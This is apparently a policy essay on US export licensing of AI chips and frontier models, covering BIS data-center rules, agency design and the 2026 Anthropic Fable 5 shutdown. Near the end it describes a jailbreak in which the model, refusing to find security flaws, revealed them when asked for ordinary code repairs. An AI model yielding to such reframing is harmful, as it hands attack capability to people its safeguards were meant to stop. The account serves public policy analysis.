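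The rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". An operator cannot avoid the requirement by giving a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Bangkok and 400 in Osaka if the sites work together. But if the customer rented 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators and ran a separate job at each site, it would have 7,000 chips, and apparently none of the operators would have crossed the threshold.

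Law firms also describe differently how use counts toward the threshold. WilmerHale refers to access by restricted companies, in the plural, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the total for each customer group. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s from one data center, their combined use exceeds the threshold, but no single company comes close. BIS should specify which total counts before it asks anyone to comply.

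The rule also covers some customers that are not restricted themselves. According to Holland & Knight, computing power counts if a customer from an unlisted country uses it to train models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The operator in Bangkok therefore needs some information about the companies its customers serve.

BIS expects suppliers to obtain records of the data center's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data center cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. This puts much of the burden of proof on private companies, which is a sensible way to get information BIS could not collect alone. But a supplier that wants the sale has little reason to examine a plausible answer closely.

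The obligations continue after delivery. If the Bangkok operator starts with harmless customers and later gives a Chinese company access above the threshold, the rule treats that change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator must get a license. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the operator needs the license even if it played no part in the original export. Suppliers that ship without a license must warn their buyers about this requirement.

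Smaller data centers may need a license under an older provision. Suppose an operator has 600 H100s and rents 400 to a Chinese company. Those 400 chips provide only about 6.3 million TPP, but BIS asserts in the November rule's preamble that an existing control applies when a restricted company uses more than half of a data center's computing power. BIS says this has always been true and advises companies that violated the control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. A company that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions now has to decide whether to report conduct it had good reason to think was legal.

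The one exemption covers computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that ranks products in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and systems that generate new text, images or software do not qualify. Katten found the exemption inconsistent with the preamble, which says that operators serving these systems need a license after 90 days.

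### The five countries and the Emirates

The rule requires a license for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. The Bangkok operator therefore needs a license to receive its chips and may need another if its customers change. BIS can add countries to the list. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may also respond to governments that tolerate evasion, including by restricting imports from their countries.

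The monthly reports that keep American-owned buyers exempt must name the parties and their ultimate parents and give the product, quantity, total processing performance (TPP) and destination, according to National Law Review. The exemption removes only the license requirement based on destination, so an American-owned data center in Singapore still needs permission to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company.

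Under a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates, BIS (2026) gave the UAE government and a list of approved companies access to advanced chips without individual licenses, starting in July 2026. The first list included eight AI companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). Some other companies must become US companies by April 10, 2027, or lose their approval, as Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains. Companies not on the list can ask BIS to add them.

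The July rule was badly drafted. Akin Gump's *BIS upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out that the rule created the license-free route only for chips in category 3A090.b, not for the more powerful 3A090.a chips that large data centers use. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempts transactions that involve only approved companies. Suppliers can easily check whether a company is approved, but the exemption depends on BIS having chosen the right companies and noticing when one of them changes. The general regulations do not explain why one company is on the list and its competitor is not.

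### Ninety days to get permission

Data centers that were already providing computing power above the threshold to restricted companies must obtain a license, not just apply for one, within 90 days of the rule's effective date, or by February 17, 2027. Given BIS's existing delays, an operator that applied on the first day could easily miss the deadline through no fault of its own.

Under the rule, operators without a license will "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale could not identify which existing prohibition these licenses would lift, since the chips are already installed and nobody is exporting anything. If BIS considers continued service illegal, it should say so. If it only means to refuse later orders, an operator with enough chips might accept that and keep its Chinese customers.

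BIS will review applications under the data center provision case by case. It will accept comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, which leaves the agency less than a month to change the rule before existing operators reach their deadline. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

The rule also requires chip factories to get a license to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorized the designer. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, because companies from Israel cannot qualify for the "authorized" category.

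### Data centers inside the United States

These rules apply to chips that leave the country. A supplier that trucks 5,000 H200s from Texas to Virginia does not need an export license. The November rule therefore does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting 1,000 of those chips in Virginia, although other restrictions might apply if the company were on a sanctions list or working for the Chinese military.

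Large American data centers do need other permissions, which vary by state and may include zoning approval, air-quality permits for generators and an agreement to connect to the electricity grid. The officials responsible for these consider land use, pollution and power supply, and have no particular reason to ask who will rent the chips or what models those customers will train. The Diffusion Rule would have required authorized American companies to keep half of their computing power in the United States, but it would not have required a license to build or run a data center there.

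Inspectors would find a licensing system easier to enforce at home than abroad, since the buildings, operators and records are within reach of American courts. However, the law does not require licenses for domestic deployments. BIS does have license requirements to enforce abroad, but it depends on foreign companies and governments for much of the evidence.

### The staff needed to monitor data centers

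The Consolidated Appropriations Act for fiscal 2024 gave BIS $191 million. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would buy about 6,400 H200s, not many more than in the Bangkok order. The same budget has to cover all the other goods BIS licenses.

BIS inspectors are already spread thin. They made 1,840 foreign checks in fiscal 2025 across all controlled goods. If 300 foreign data centers had enough chips to deserve attention and BIS visited each one twice a year, it would need to make 600 visits, or about a third of the 2025 total. Inspectors would still see each site on only two days a year.

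Site visits are also better for finding missing chips than hidden customers. An inspector can compare serial numbers with shipping records, but finding out who is using the chips requires examining contracts, payments and computer logs. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use. Electricity data would help only a little. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so a customer at the threshold of 758 chips would use about half a megawatt, or perhaps one megawatt with the rest of the servers and cooling. That is about 1 percent of the power in a 100-megawatt data center.

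The supplier reports from the five countries are similarly limited, because each describes a sale and cannot include a customer who arrives a year later. BIS lost another possible source of information when it abolished the authorized data center program, under which operators would have reported on their own facilities. Regular operator reports would be worth bringing back even without the Diffusion Rule's quotas.

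Some of the necessary skills are unusual in a licensing office. Deciding whether two sites operate "as a unified whole" requires someone who understands how AI clusters share work. Tracing a customer through Singapore and the British Virgin Islands to a parent company in Shenzhen requires an investigator who can read Chinese company records. The Energy Department, which runs some of the world's largest supercomputers, could lend engineers to BIS to help assess whether sites operate as one.

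Monitoring also depends on people staying long enough to notice changes. If BIS kept losing nearly 20 percent of its licensing staff a year and everyone were equally likely to leave, an officer who approved a four-year license would have about a 41 percent chance of still being there when it expired. The next officer would need a file listing the customers, the operator's promises and the questions BIS had left open.

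A commerce secretary or a president could personally refuse to renew the Bangkok operator's permission. Permanent staff would still have to keep that file, update the threshold as chips improved, check the operator's reports and discover that the Singapore software company had a new owner. They would also have to find out whether the operator had followed the order.

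## Decision by a standing agency

A standing agency is a permanent body with its own staff, procedures and records that decides cases under a statute. Its supporters think that the people who know a file, such as the staff who keep the Bangkok operator's, should normally decide the case too, although someone else could make the final decision. American export licensing follows this idea for most applications, which BIS decides itself.

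### The interagency process on paper

President Clinton created the current process in *Executive Order 12981* (1995), and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) follows it closely in its regulation. Suppose the Defense Department wants to refuse the Thai order for 5,000 H200 chips, while Commerce, State and Energy would approve it. Defense must give BIS its reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. The dispute then goes to the Operating Committee, where BIS's regulation allows the supplier to present information in person at an open session.

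The committee's chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, normally considers each department's recommendation and decides alone. Title 50 of the U.S. Code lets the committee settle disputes over jet-engine hot sections and a few other technologies by majority vote. In other cases, voting begins one level up.

| Level | Who takes part | How it decides | Latest day | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
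| Operating Committee | Representatives of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | The chair decides alone | 53 | A Senate-confirmed official of a dissenting department |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the same departments | Majority vote | 69 | The head of a dissenting department |
| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries | Majority vote | 85 | The head of a dissenting department |
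| President | The president | Personal decision | No limit | Nobody within this process |

Days are counted from the date BIS registers the application, assuming that every stage takes its full time and nothing pauses the count. In the Thai case, Defense would probably lose both votes by 3 to 1, and the Defense Secretary would then have until day 90 to write to the president.

These rules favor Commerce. It appoints the official who makes the first decision, and Defense must then win over two of the other three departments to reverse that decision. An analyst who suspects a problem also needs his superiors' support to appeal, because a more senior official has to sign each appeal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA may attend but cannot vote.

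The voting rules are also out of date. Clinton's order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999 but is still listed as a reviewer in BIS's regulation. The four remaining departments can split 2–2, and neither the order nor the regulation has a rule for a tie.

The order expressly creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so the supplier could not use it to demand an answer on day 91. The days that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spends checking the buyer or seeking assurances from the Thai government also don't count toward the deadline. The regulation gives the Operating Committee's chair 14 days to decide, but BIS's *Operating Committee* page gives 14 days as the average. Congress set a shorter overall target of 30 days for most licenses, but under the U.S. Code the Commerce Secretary need only make "best efforts"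 to meet it.

### Approvals, denials and returned applications

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023* has the last full breakdown of outcomes. The bureau's fiscal year 2025 report gives the latest volume and processing time, and Export Law Blog gives some figures for 2014.

| Year | Processed | Approved | Returned without action | Denied | Average days |
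|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | about 31,000 | not given | not given | 321 (1%) | 23 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 37,943 | 32,365 (85%) | 4,998 (13%) | 580 (2%) | 38 |
| 2025 | about 30,500 | not given | not given | not given | 62 |

BIS returns some applications because they are incomplete and others because the exporter does not need a license, so not all returns are disguised refusals. But leaving returns out makes the approval rate look much higher. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found in *BIS Best Data Practices Part 2* that including them lowers the approval rate for China by 20 percentage points. With returns included, the government approved 69.9 percent of China-related applications in fiscal 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *US approved 70 per cent of export licence applications from China*.

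The departments rarely take their disagreements far. In fiscal 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases, fewer than 2 percent of the applications BIS processed. Only 45 went on to the assistant secretaries, and BIS doesn't report how many reached the board or the president. Some of the 614 were disputes that departments started only to get information. Officials at the reviewing departments told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had sometimes recommended denial because BIS shares more information once a dispute begins (*Export Controls*, 2025).

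### A bureau, a commission and a European regulator

The under secretary who heads BIS answers to the Commerce Secretary, and the president can dismiss either of them. This makes it easy to coordinate licensing with diplomacy and trade policy, but also for superiors to intervene in a case.

A commission spreads the same authority among several people. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has five members, no more than three of them from the same party, who decide by majority vote. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent for staggered five-year terms. The NRC is a useful comparison because it licenses both nuclear exports and domestic reactors, whereas BIS has no license requirement for domestic data centers. In August 2023, the NRC suspended a general permission to export certain nuclear materials to China, and BIS tightened its own nuclear controls three days later. The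 NRC's independence has limits. In 1980, President Carter overrode its refusal to allow uranium exports to India, and the president's power to dismiss commissioners is in dispute.

Five commissioners could not vote on every chip sale, since BIS's 2025 workload comes to about 120 applications per working day. A chip commission would have to leave routine cases to its staff and decide only the hard ones. If hard cases were as rare as those that reached the assistant secretaries in fiscal 2023, the commissioners would vote on about one a week, which is manageable.

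The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models across the European Union's 27 countries. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents and test a model. Under Article 93, it can also request that a developer restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

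Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can release a model without the European Commission's approval, which a licensing system would require. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if a model meets the Act's test for "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office can then open a dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises binding instead of restricting the model. Harmless models therefore reach the market without delay, but a dangerous one may already have millions of users when the office acts.

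The AI Office is not fully independent either. It belongs to the Commission, whose members are mostly politicians nominated by national governments. No single government can order it to restrict a model, which is an advantage over BIS, though any of the 27 member governments can lobby it. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there is little to learn yet from how it uses them.

### Experience and turnover

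Supporters of a standing agency argue that staff who handle many similar applications learn to recognize the dangerous ones. They add that fixed procedures lead staff to treat similar cases alike and keep a record, and that permanent employees can resist politicians' short-term demands. If these claims are true, an agency should make better decisions than a secretary or president who reviews a few cases a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has licensed exports for long enough that its history can be used to test them.

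BIS has extensive experience deciding license applications. Its officers decided 189,814 between fiscal 2018 and 2022, including 24,048 for exports to China, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024), which judged their work on the China cases adequate. The auditors examined 76 of the 17,801 approvals for China and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

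That is encouraging, but a sample of 76 licenses is small. Even if the auditors chose them at random, finding no errors is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an error rate of up to about 3.9 percent, or almost 700 improper approvals. The auditors also tested whether officers had followed the regulations, and goods approved under those regulations could still have reached the Chinese military.

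Licensing officers seldom find out what happens to exported goods, because BIS makes few checks abroad. Smugglers often don't apply for licenses, so officers may never see the most instructive cases. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, BIS learned from this case through criminal investigators rather than its own licensing files.

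Experienced staff also need enough time for each case. GAO found that BIS processed 53 percent more applications in 2023 than in 2013, while the part of the bureau that handles licensing grew from 217 funded positions to 218. Applications per position rose from about 114 to about 174. BIS's total funding roughly doubled over a similar period, but most of the new positions went to enforcement and to an office that protects communications supply chains.

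An agency can also lose knowledge when employees leave. BIS last prepared a bureau-wide workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials could not confirm whether anyone had used the plan after that, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

The losses since January 2025 have been much worse. Ten of the 12 most senior posts in the licensing arm have changed hands, according to Transport Topics. Nine of the senior officials who left had worked at BIS for at least a decade, under presidents of both parties. The director responsible for semiconductor licensing and at least 15 licensing officers also left. A person familiar with the bureau's operations described many of those who left as disgruntled workers who did not want to change how they did their jobs. Several exporters complained to CSIS that BIS now lacks staff who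 know enough about semiconductors.

An agency would need more than experience with chips to license frontier models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that CAISI has conducted more than 40 model evaluations with a staff of roughly 30. An agency that licensed both chips and models would need, and have to retain, CAISI's testers as well as BIS's licensing officers.

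### Consistency and the written record

Records can expose inconsistent decisions. Defense officials searching old licenses for precedents discovered seven from which BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed to. BIS told GAO that in five cases it had removed conditions that repeated the exporter's own assurances or did not apply to the sale, and that it had ultimately imposed conditions in the other two. BIS may have been right about each condition, but Defense found out by accident and could easily have gone on believing that the conditions were in force.

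Reviewers don't always work from the same facts. BIS writes reports on the reliability of foreign buyers and stores them on a classified site that only a few Defense and Energy employees can open. Energy officials told GAO that they sometimes don't know a report exists. The departments could disagree about the Bangkok buyer just because one has read the report on it and another has not. GAO recommended giving reviewers access to all relevant information, and Commerce agreed.

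BIS has had trouble meeting its own deadlines since before the recent departures. Its regulations give it 14 days to answer an exporter who asks which control list entry covers a product. In fiscal 2023, by its own account, it took an average of 201 days. In the US-China Business Council's July 2026 survey, only 30 percent of firms thought BIS followed its established procedures and timelines to a moderate or great extent. The figure for other export control agencies, such as the Defense Department's technology security office, was 47 percent.

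The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made less information public. It must send Congress a report by December 31 each year. In its report for fiscal 2025, BIS mentions an indictment from March 2026, so it finished the report at least two months late. The main text includes processing times, which the law requires, but no approval or denial rates. Miller & Chevalier found that BIS engaged with the public less than usual during the first year and a half of the second Trump administration.

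Critics can still use an imperfect record. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), used the bureau's own processing times to argue that licensing had slowed sharply. If a secretary decided applications personally, Congress would have little to compare unless it required him to keep similar records.

### Pressure from political superiors

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied about 1 percent of export license applications in 2014, under President Obama, and about 2 percent in fiscal 2023, under President Biden, with a Republican administration in between. Two years of data are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that permanent staff keep routine licensing fairly stable when administrations change.

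The suspension of licensing in early 2025 was a harder test. Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025) reported that some applications began moving again in late February, around the time the bureau's chief of staff replaced its acting head. The regulations had not changed and the licensing officers still had their jobs, but they could not issue licenses without their superiors' consent.

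Officials can also ignore good advice from permanent staff. Several people told Transport Topics that career employees had warned Kessler that his rule on companies owned by listed firms would be hard to implement. He issued it anyway, and China cited it when restricting exports of rare earth magnets. The person familiar with BIS's operations disputed this account.

Voters choose a president partly to set policy toward China, so a licensing officer should not be able to block a stricter policy because she preferred the old one. A White House spokesman defended BIS's "nimble and hands-on approach" as a way to carry out the president's agenda. That is a fair defense of changing the rules for all H200 buyers, but a much weaker one of deciding whether a particular buyer near Bangkok satisfies them, which depends on evidence about that buyer. BIS's structure does little to keep these decisions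 separate, because the same under secretary can write the policy and screen every application. A commission with fixed terms would separate them better, provided that the commissioners could not be dismissed over a single vote.

### Capture and the promotion of exports

Some critics expect an agency that deals with the same companies every day to end up serving those companies' interests. Their best evidence is that BIS approved 2,641 of 3,934 license applications involving Chinese companies on the Entity List between 2018 and 2023, or about two-thirds, according to figures reported by Export Compliance Daily. That rate seems generous for companies that the government itself considers security risks.

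By value, however, the government approved only about 40 percent of applications involving these companies in 2021, or $222 billion of nearly $560 billion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024). BIS also said that many applications did not involve shipments to the listed company. An American firm might need a license to sell test equipment to a foreign factory because the factory made parts for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The dollar values also far exceed actual trade. American companies exported only $8.5 billion of goods under BIS licenses in fiscal 2023.

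High approval rates are also normal in other licensing systems. The State Department denied 0.7 percent of applications to export military items in fiscal 2021 and approved 81 percent, according to CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices Part 1*. Officials may be lenient, or exporters may know the rules and not apply for sales that have no chance of approval. BIS's published totals do not separate highly sensitive items from harmless ones, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

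Rasser, who favors a statutory agency for reviewing frontier models, replies that companies have more influence when no such agency exists. He points out that the restrictions on Anthropic's models followed a private report from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary. He would require published findings, limits on officials' moves into industry, and funding from Congress instead of fees. BIS already meets the last condition because ECRA forbids it to charge for licenses, whereas the NRC recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Rasser is right that a secretary is easier to reach than a well-designed agency, but exporters already hire lawyers with connections at BIS, so an agency needs his safeguards from the start.

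Export promotion is a more serious problem at BIS because it is part of the bureau's job. Its mission combines national security with "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". In 2025, the bureau opened more tariff investigations on national security grounds than it had under any earlier administration, and it helped negotiate AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Officials who have just negotiated a chip deal are badly placed to judge whether the buyers are safe.

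Congress faced a similar conflict in 1974, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to the new NRC. Defenders of BIS can argue that chips are different because American security depends partly on American companies staying ahead, and companies that lose foreign customers have less to spend on research. They can also point out that the Defense Department reviews applications and has no sales to promote. But Defense has only one vote in four. Commerce could keep its economic expertise and still move the deal-making and tariff work out of BIS, so that licensing officers would have no deals to promote.

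### Slowness and excess caution

A standing agency can work quickly. BIS processed about as many applications in 2014 as in 2025, in little more than a third of the time. In Britain, officials closed 66 percent of standard individual applications within 20 working days in the first quarter of 2026, and 92 percent within 60, according to the UK government's *Strategic export controls commentary*. The comparison is rough because these figures cover one of Britain's two licensing systems, and British and American exporters sell different goods under different rules. But BIS's own history shows that staffing and instructions from above greatly affect speed.

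Even 23 days would be too long if a model were already helping people attack hospitals or power grids, so an agency needs an emergency procedure that does not require four departments to agree first. The NRC can make an order effective immediately when public safety requires it, and the company can ask for a hearing afterward. BIS can act just as fast with an "is informed" letter, so the need for speed does not by itself justify giving the decision to a cabinet secretary.

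Excess caution is harder to correct. An official who approves chips that end up in a Chinese weapons laboratory may face an investigation, but probably nobody will investigate if he refuses a harmless sale. Congress concluded that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was too cautious, and in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 it told the commission to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear energy.

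BIS approved 85 percent of license applications in fiscal 2023, which does not look like excess caution, although the figure omits sales that exporters never proposed. A secretary would face the same blame for a dangerous approval, probably more publicly, but might also get credit for a large export deal, which a licensing officer would not. That credit could make a secretary more willing to approve exports without necessarily improving his judgment of the buyer.

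### The Cato Institute's case against both systems

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes requiring government approval before a model's release. Writing for the institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that any agency with this power would probably bring regulatory capture, politicization and legal uncertainty. He compares such an agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which he accuses of imposing extra reviews on some drugs for political reasons. He sees a greater risk of retaliation with AI because people use it to create speech. An administration that disliked a model's political answers could delay its release and call the delay a safety review.

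Yet Londoño thinks the informal vetting of summer 2026 may be worse than an "FDA for AI". An agency created by Congress would at least have defined powers, and it would have to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons and allow appeals. He argues that in the White House's process, nobody outside the government knew what made a model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to have the restrictions lifted.

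Londoño wants Congress to create a system that applies only to significant risks. This is more sensible than keeping the present arrangement, but his own objections still apply because somebody would have to decide which risks are significant. Rasser addresses this problem more directly. He agrees that CAISI is too exposed to politics because the Commerce Secretary can replace its leaders, and concludes that a new agency needs fixed terms and protected funding.

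Londoño also overstates what formal procedure achieves when he writes that an FDA-style process "guarantees due process". BIS has formal procedures too, and they have not prevented long delays. But an exporter waiting on BIS at least knows when its answer is overdue. When Anthropic received Lutnick's letter on June 12, the government had no deadline for justifying or lifting the order.

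## Decision by a senior officeholder

Lutnick signed the June 12 letter himself. The letter is the clearest case so far of a senior officeholder using licensing powers against an AI model.

People who want a senior official to hold the power to deny licenses can argue that some dangers need an answer within hours, that the best evidence is often secret, and that several departments may have to act together. They can add that voters and Congress should know whom to blame when a decision goes wrong. An agency might meet one or two of these needs as well as a senior official, but supporters would say that only someone near the top of government can meet all four.

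### The case for one political official

Suppose the National Security Agency learns one morning that a foreign group is using an American model to break into hospital networks. An ordinary license review could take months. A secretary could call the developer, listen to its answer and sign an order that afternoon.

But BIS can send an "is informed" letter as quickly as a secretary can act. Kessler told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The advantage of a secretary is a greater willingness to make risky decisions. A licensing officer who shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users on her own judgment would risk her career, and she might reasonably wait for someone senior to agree.

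A secretary can also read intelligence that few licensing officers may see. However, an expert can get a security clearance much more easily than a secretary can learn to assess a classified report on a flaw in a model's safeguards, so the secretary usually has to trust somebody's summary. In the June 2 executive order, President Trump left a similar technical judgment to the NSA's director, who decides after classified tests which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Secrecy also keeps the evidence from the developer, which is often best placed to find a mistake in it.

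The argument about coordination is stronger for a president than for a secretary. The Treasury worries about attacks on banks, the Defense Department about foreign armies, and the State Department about allies that depend on American models. Lutnick can't give orders to any of them. A president can, but could use that power to prevent a debate between departments as well as to settle one. Kessler told the committee that the June order went through no interagency review. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said afterward that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The State Department could have raised that before the order went out.

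Accountability is the best of the four arguments. How much risk to accept in return for a useful product is partly a political question, and few people know who chairs the Operating Committee. Within six days of the June order, members of Congress had written to Lutnick by name (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). But Congress can blame an official fairly only if it can find out what he knew and why he acted. Voters have even less control. They don't elect secretaries, they judge a president on everything at once, and they can't vote against one in his second term.

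### The June 2 executive order

In the White House's published text of Trump's order of June 2, 2026, the disclaimer of licensing covers only "this section", the part that sets up the voluntary framework. Another section preserves whatever authority existing laws give to the heads of departments, so Lutnick could use export law ten days later without breaching the order. Developers could still reasonably have taken the order as a promise that they would not need the government's permission to release a model. The Center for American Progress calls Lutnick's action a stark contradiction of the order, which is a fair criticism of the policy but misreads the text.

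The order also gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework and set the threshold for covered models. Lutnick acted on June 12, seven weeks before that deadline.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks, so the company first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, which used it to repair their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how officials lost trust in Anthropic as that group grew. The administration approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before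 Fable 5 came out.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that another person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

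Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Fable refused to look for security flaws in some code but revealed them when the researchers asked for ordinary repairs. Amazon informed Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy did so the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he stressed that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

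Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday. Until further notice, the company needed an individual license to provide either model to any destination abroad or any foreign person anywhere, News Times reports. Lutnick mentioned a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not explain how they would get access or what officials had discovered.

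Lutnick gave two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a provision of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against supplying the military intelligence services of particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use these grounds for a license requirement covering every foreign person. The risk that a Russian intelligence officer might open an account in Toronto would justify checking accounts there, but it's a weak reason to apply the license requirement to everyone in the city.

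American citizens lost access too, although the order did not restrict them. To keep serving them, Anthropic would have had to know every user's citizenship or immigration status, which an email address and a payment card do not show. If a company in Ohio had a thousand employees using Fable under one contract, Anthropic would have been allowed to serve those with green cards but not those with work visas. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so Anthropic could not build an identity check first. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

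The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The restriction took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to defend their systems, although Amazon's finding concerned the safeguards on Fable 5.

### The restoration and its terms

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce Department officials and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on Monday, June 15. Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. By Thursday, Politico was reporting that the two sides were working on a deal.

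On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees after two weeks without it. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he withdrew the June 12 controls entirely, citing BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored public access on July 1.

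Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* lists the terms of the withdrawal: Anthropic would look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. To get two models back, Anthropic made promises about models that it had not yet released and that nobody had shown to be dangerous. Some of these promises may have required little new effort, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's broader program of early government access and joint research as partly a continuation of work it already did.

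Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a separate system that screens requests to the model. According to the company, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Katie Moussouris, head of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, the fix works better than she predicted, though it does appear to have made the model less useful to defenders.

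### Two accounts of June 12

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, published the administration's version the next day. At least part of it is secondhand, since he presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Anthropic gave its version that Friday night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Unnamed people on both sides have since added details.

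| Disputed point | Sacks and administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to act, and used export controls as a last resort | The government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes |
| The request | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable; chief executive Dario Amodei refused | Take both models down because of a threat that officials did not describe |
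| The jailbreak | It gave users the abilities of a cyberweapon | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| Chinese access | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access | The White House never raised this when discussing the jailbreak |

No independent account establishes what the two sides said that day. Amodei may have refused to withdraw Fable without refusing to improve its safeguards, and officials in a hurry may have thought he was refusing both. The suspicion about China comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Semafor, which could not determine how the government had arrived at it.

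Anthropic showed Amazon's report on the jailbreak to Moussouris, who has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She concluded that Fable had done what defenders need a model to do every day (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. But Anthropic chose Moussouris, and the signatories didn't have to test the model.

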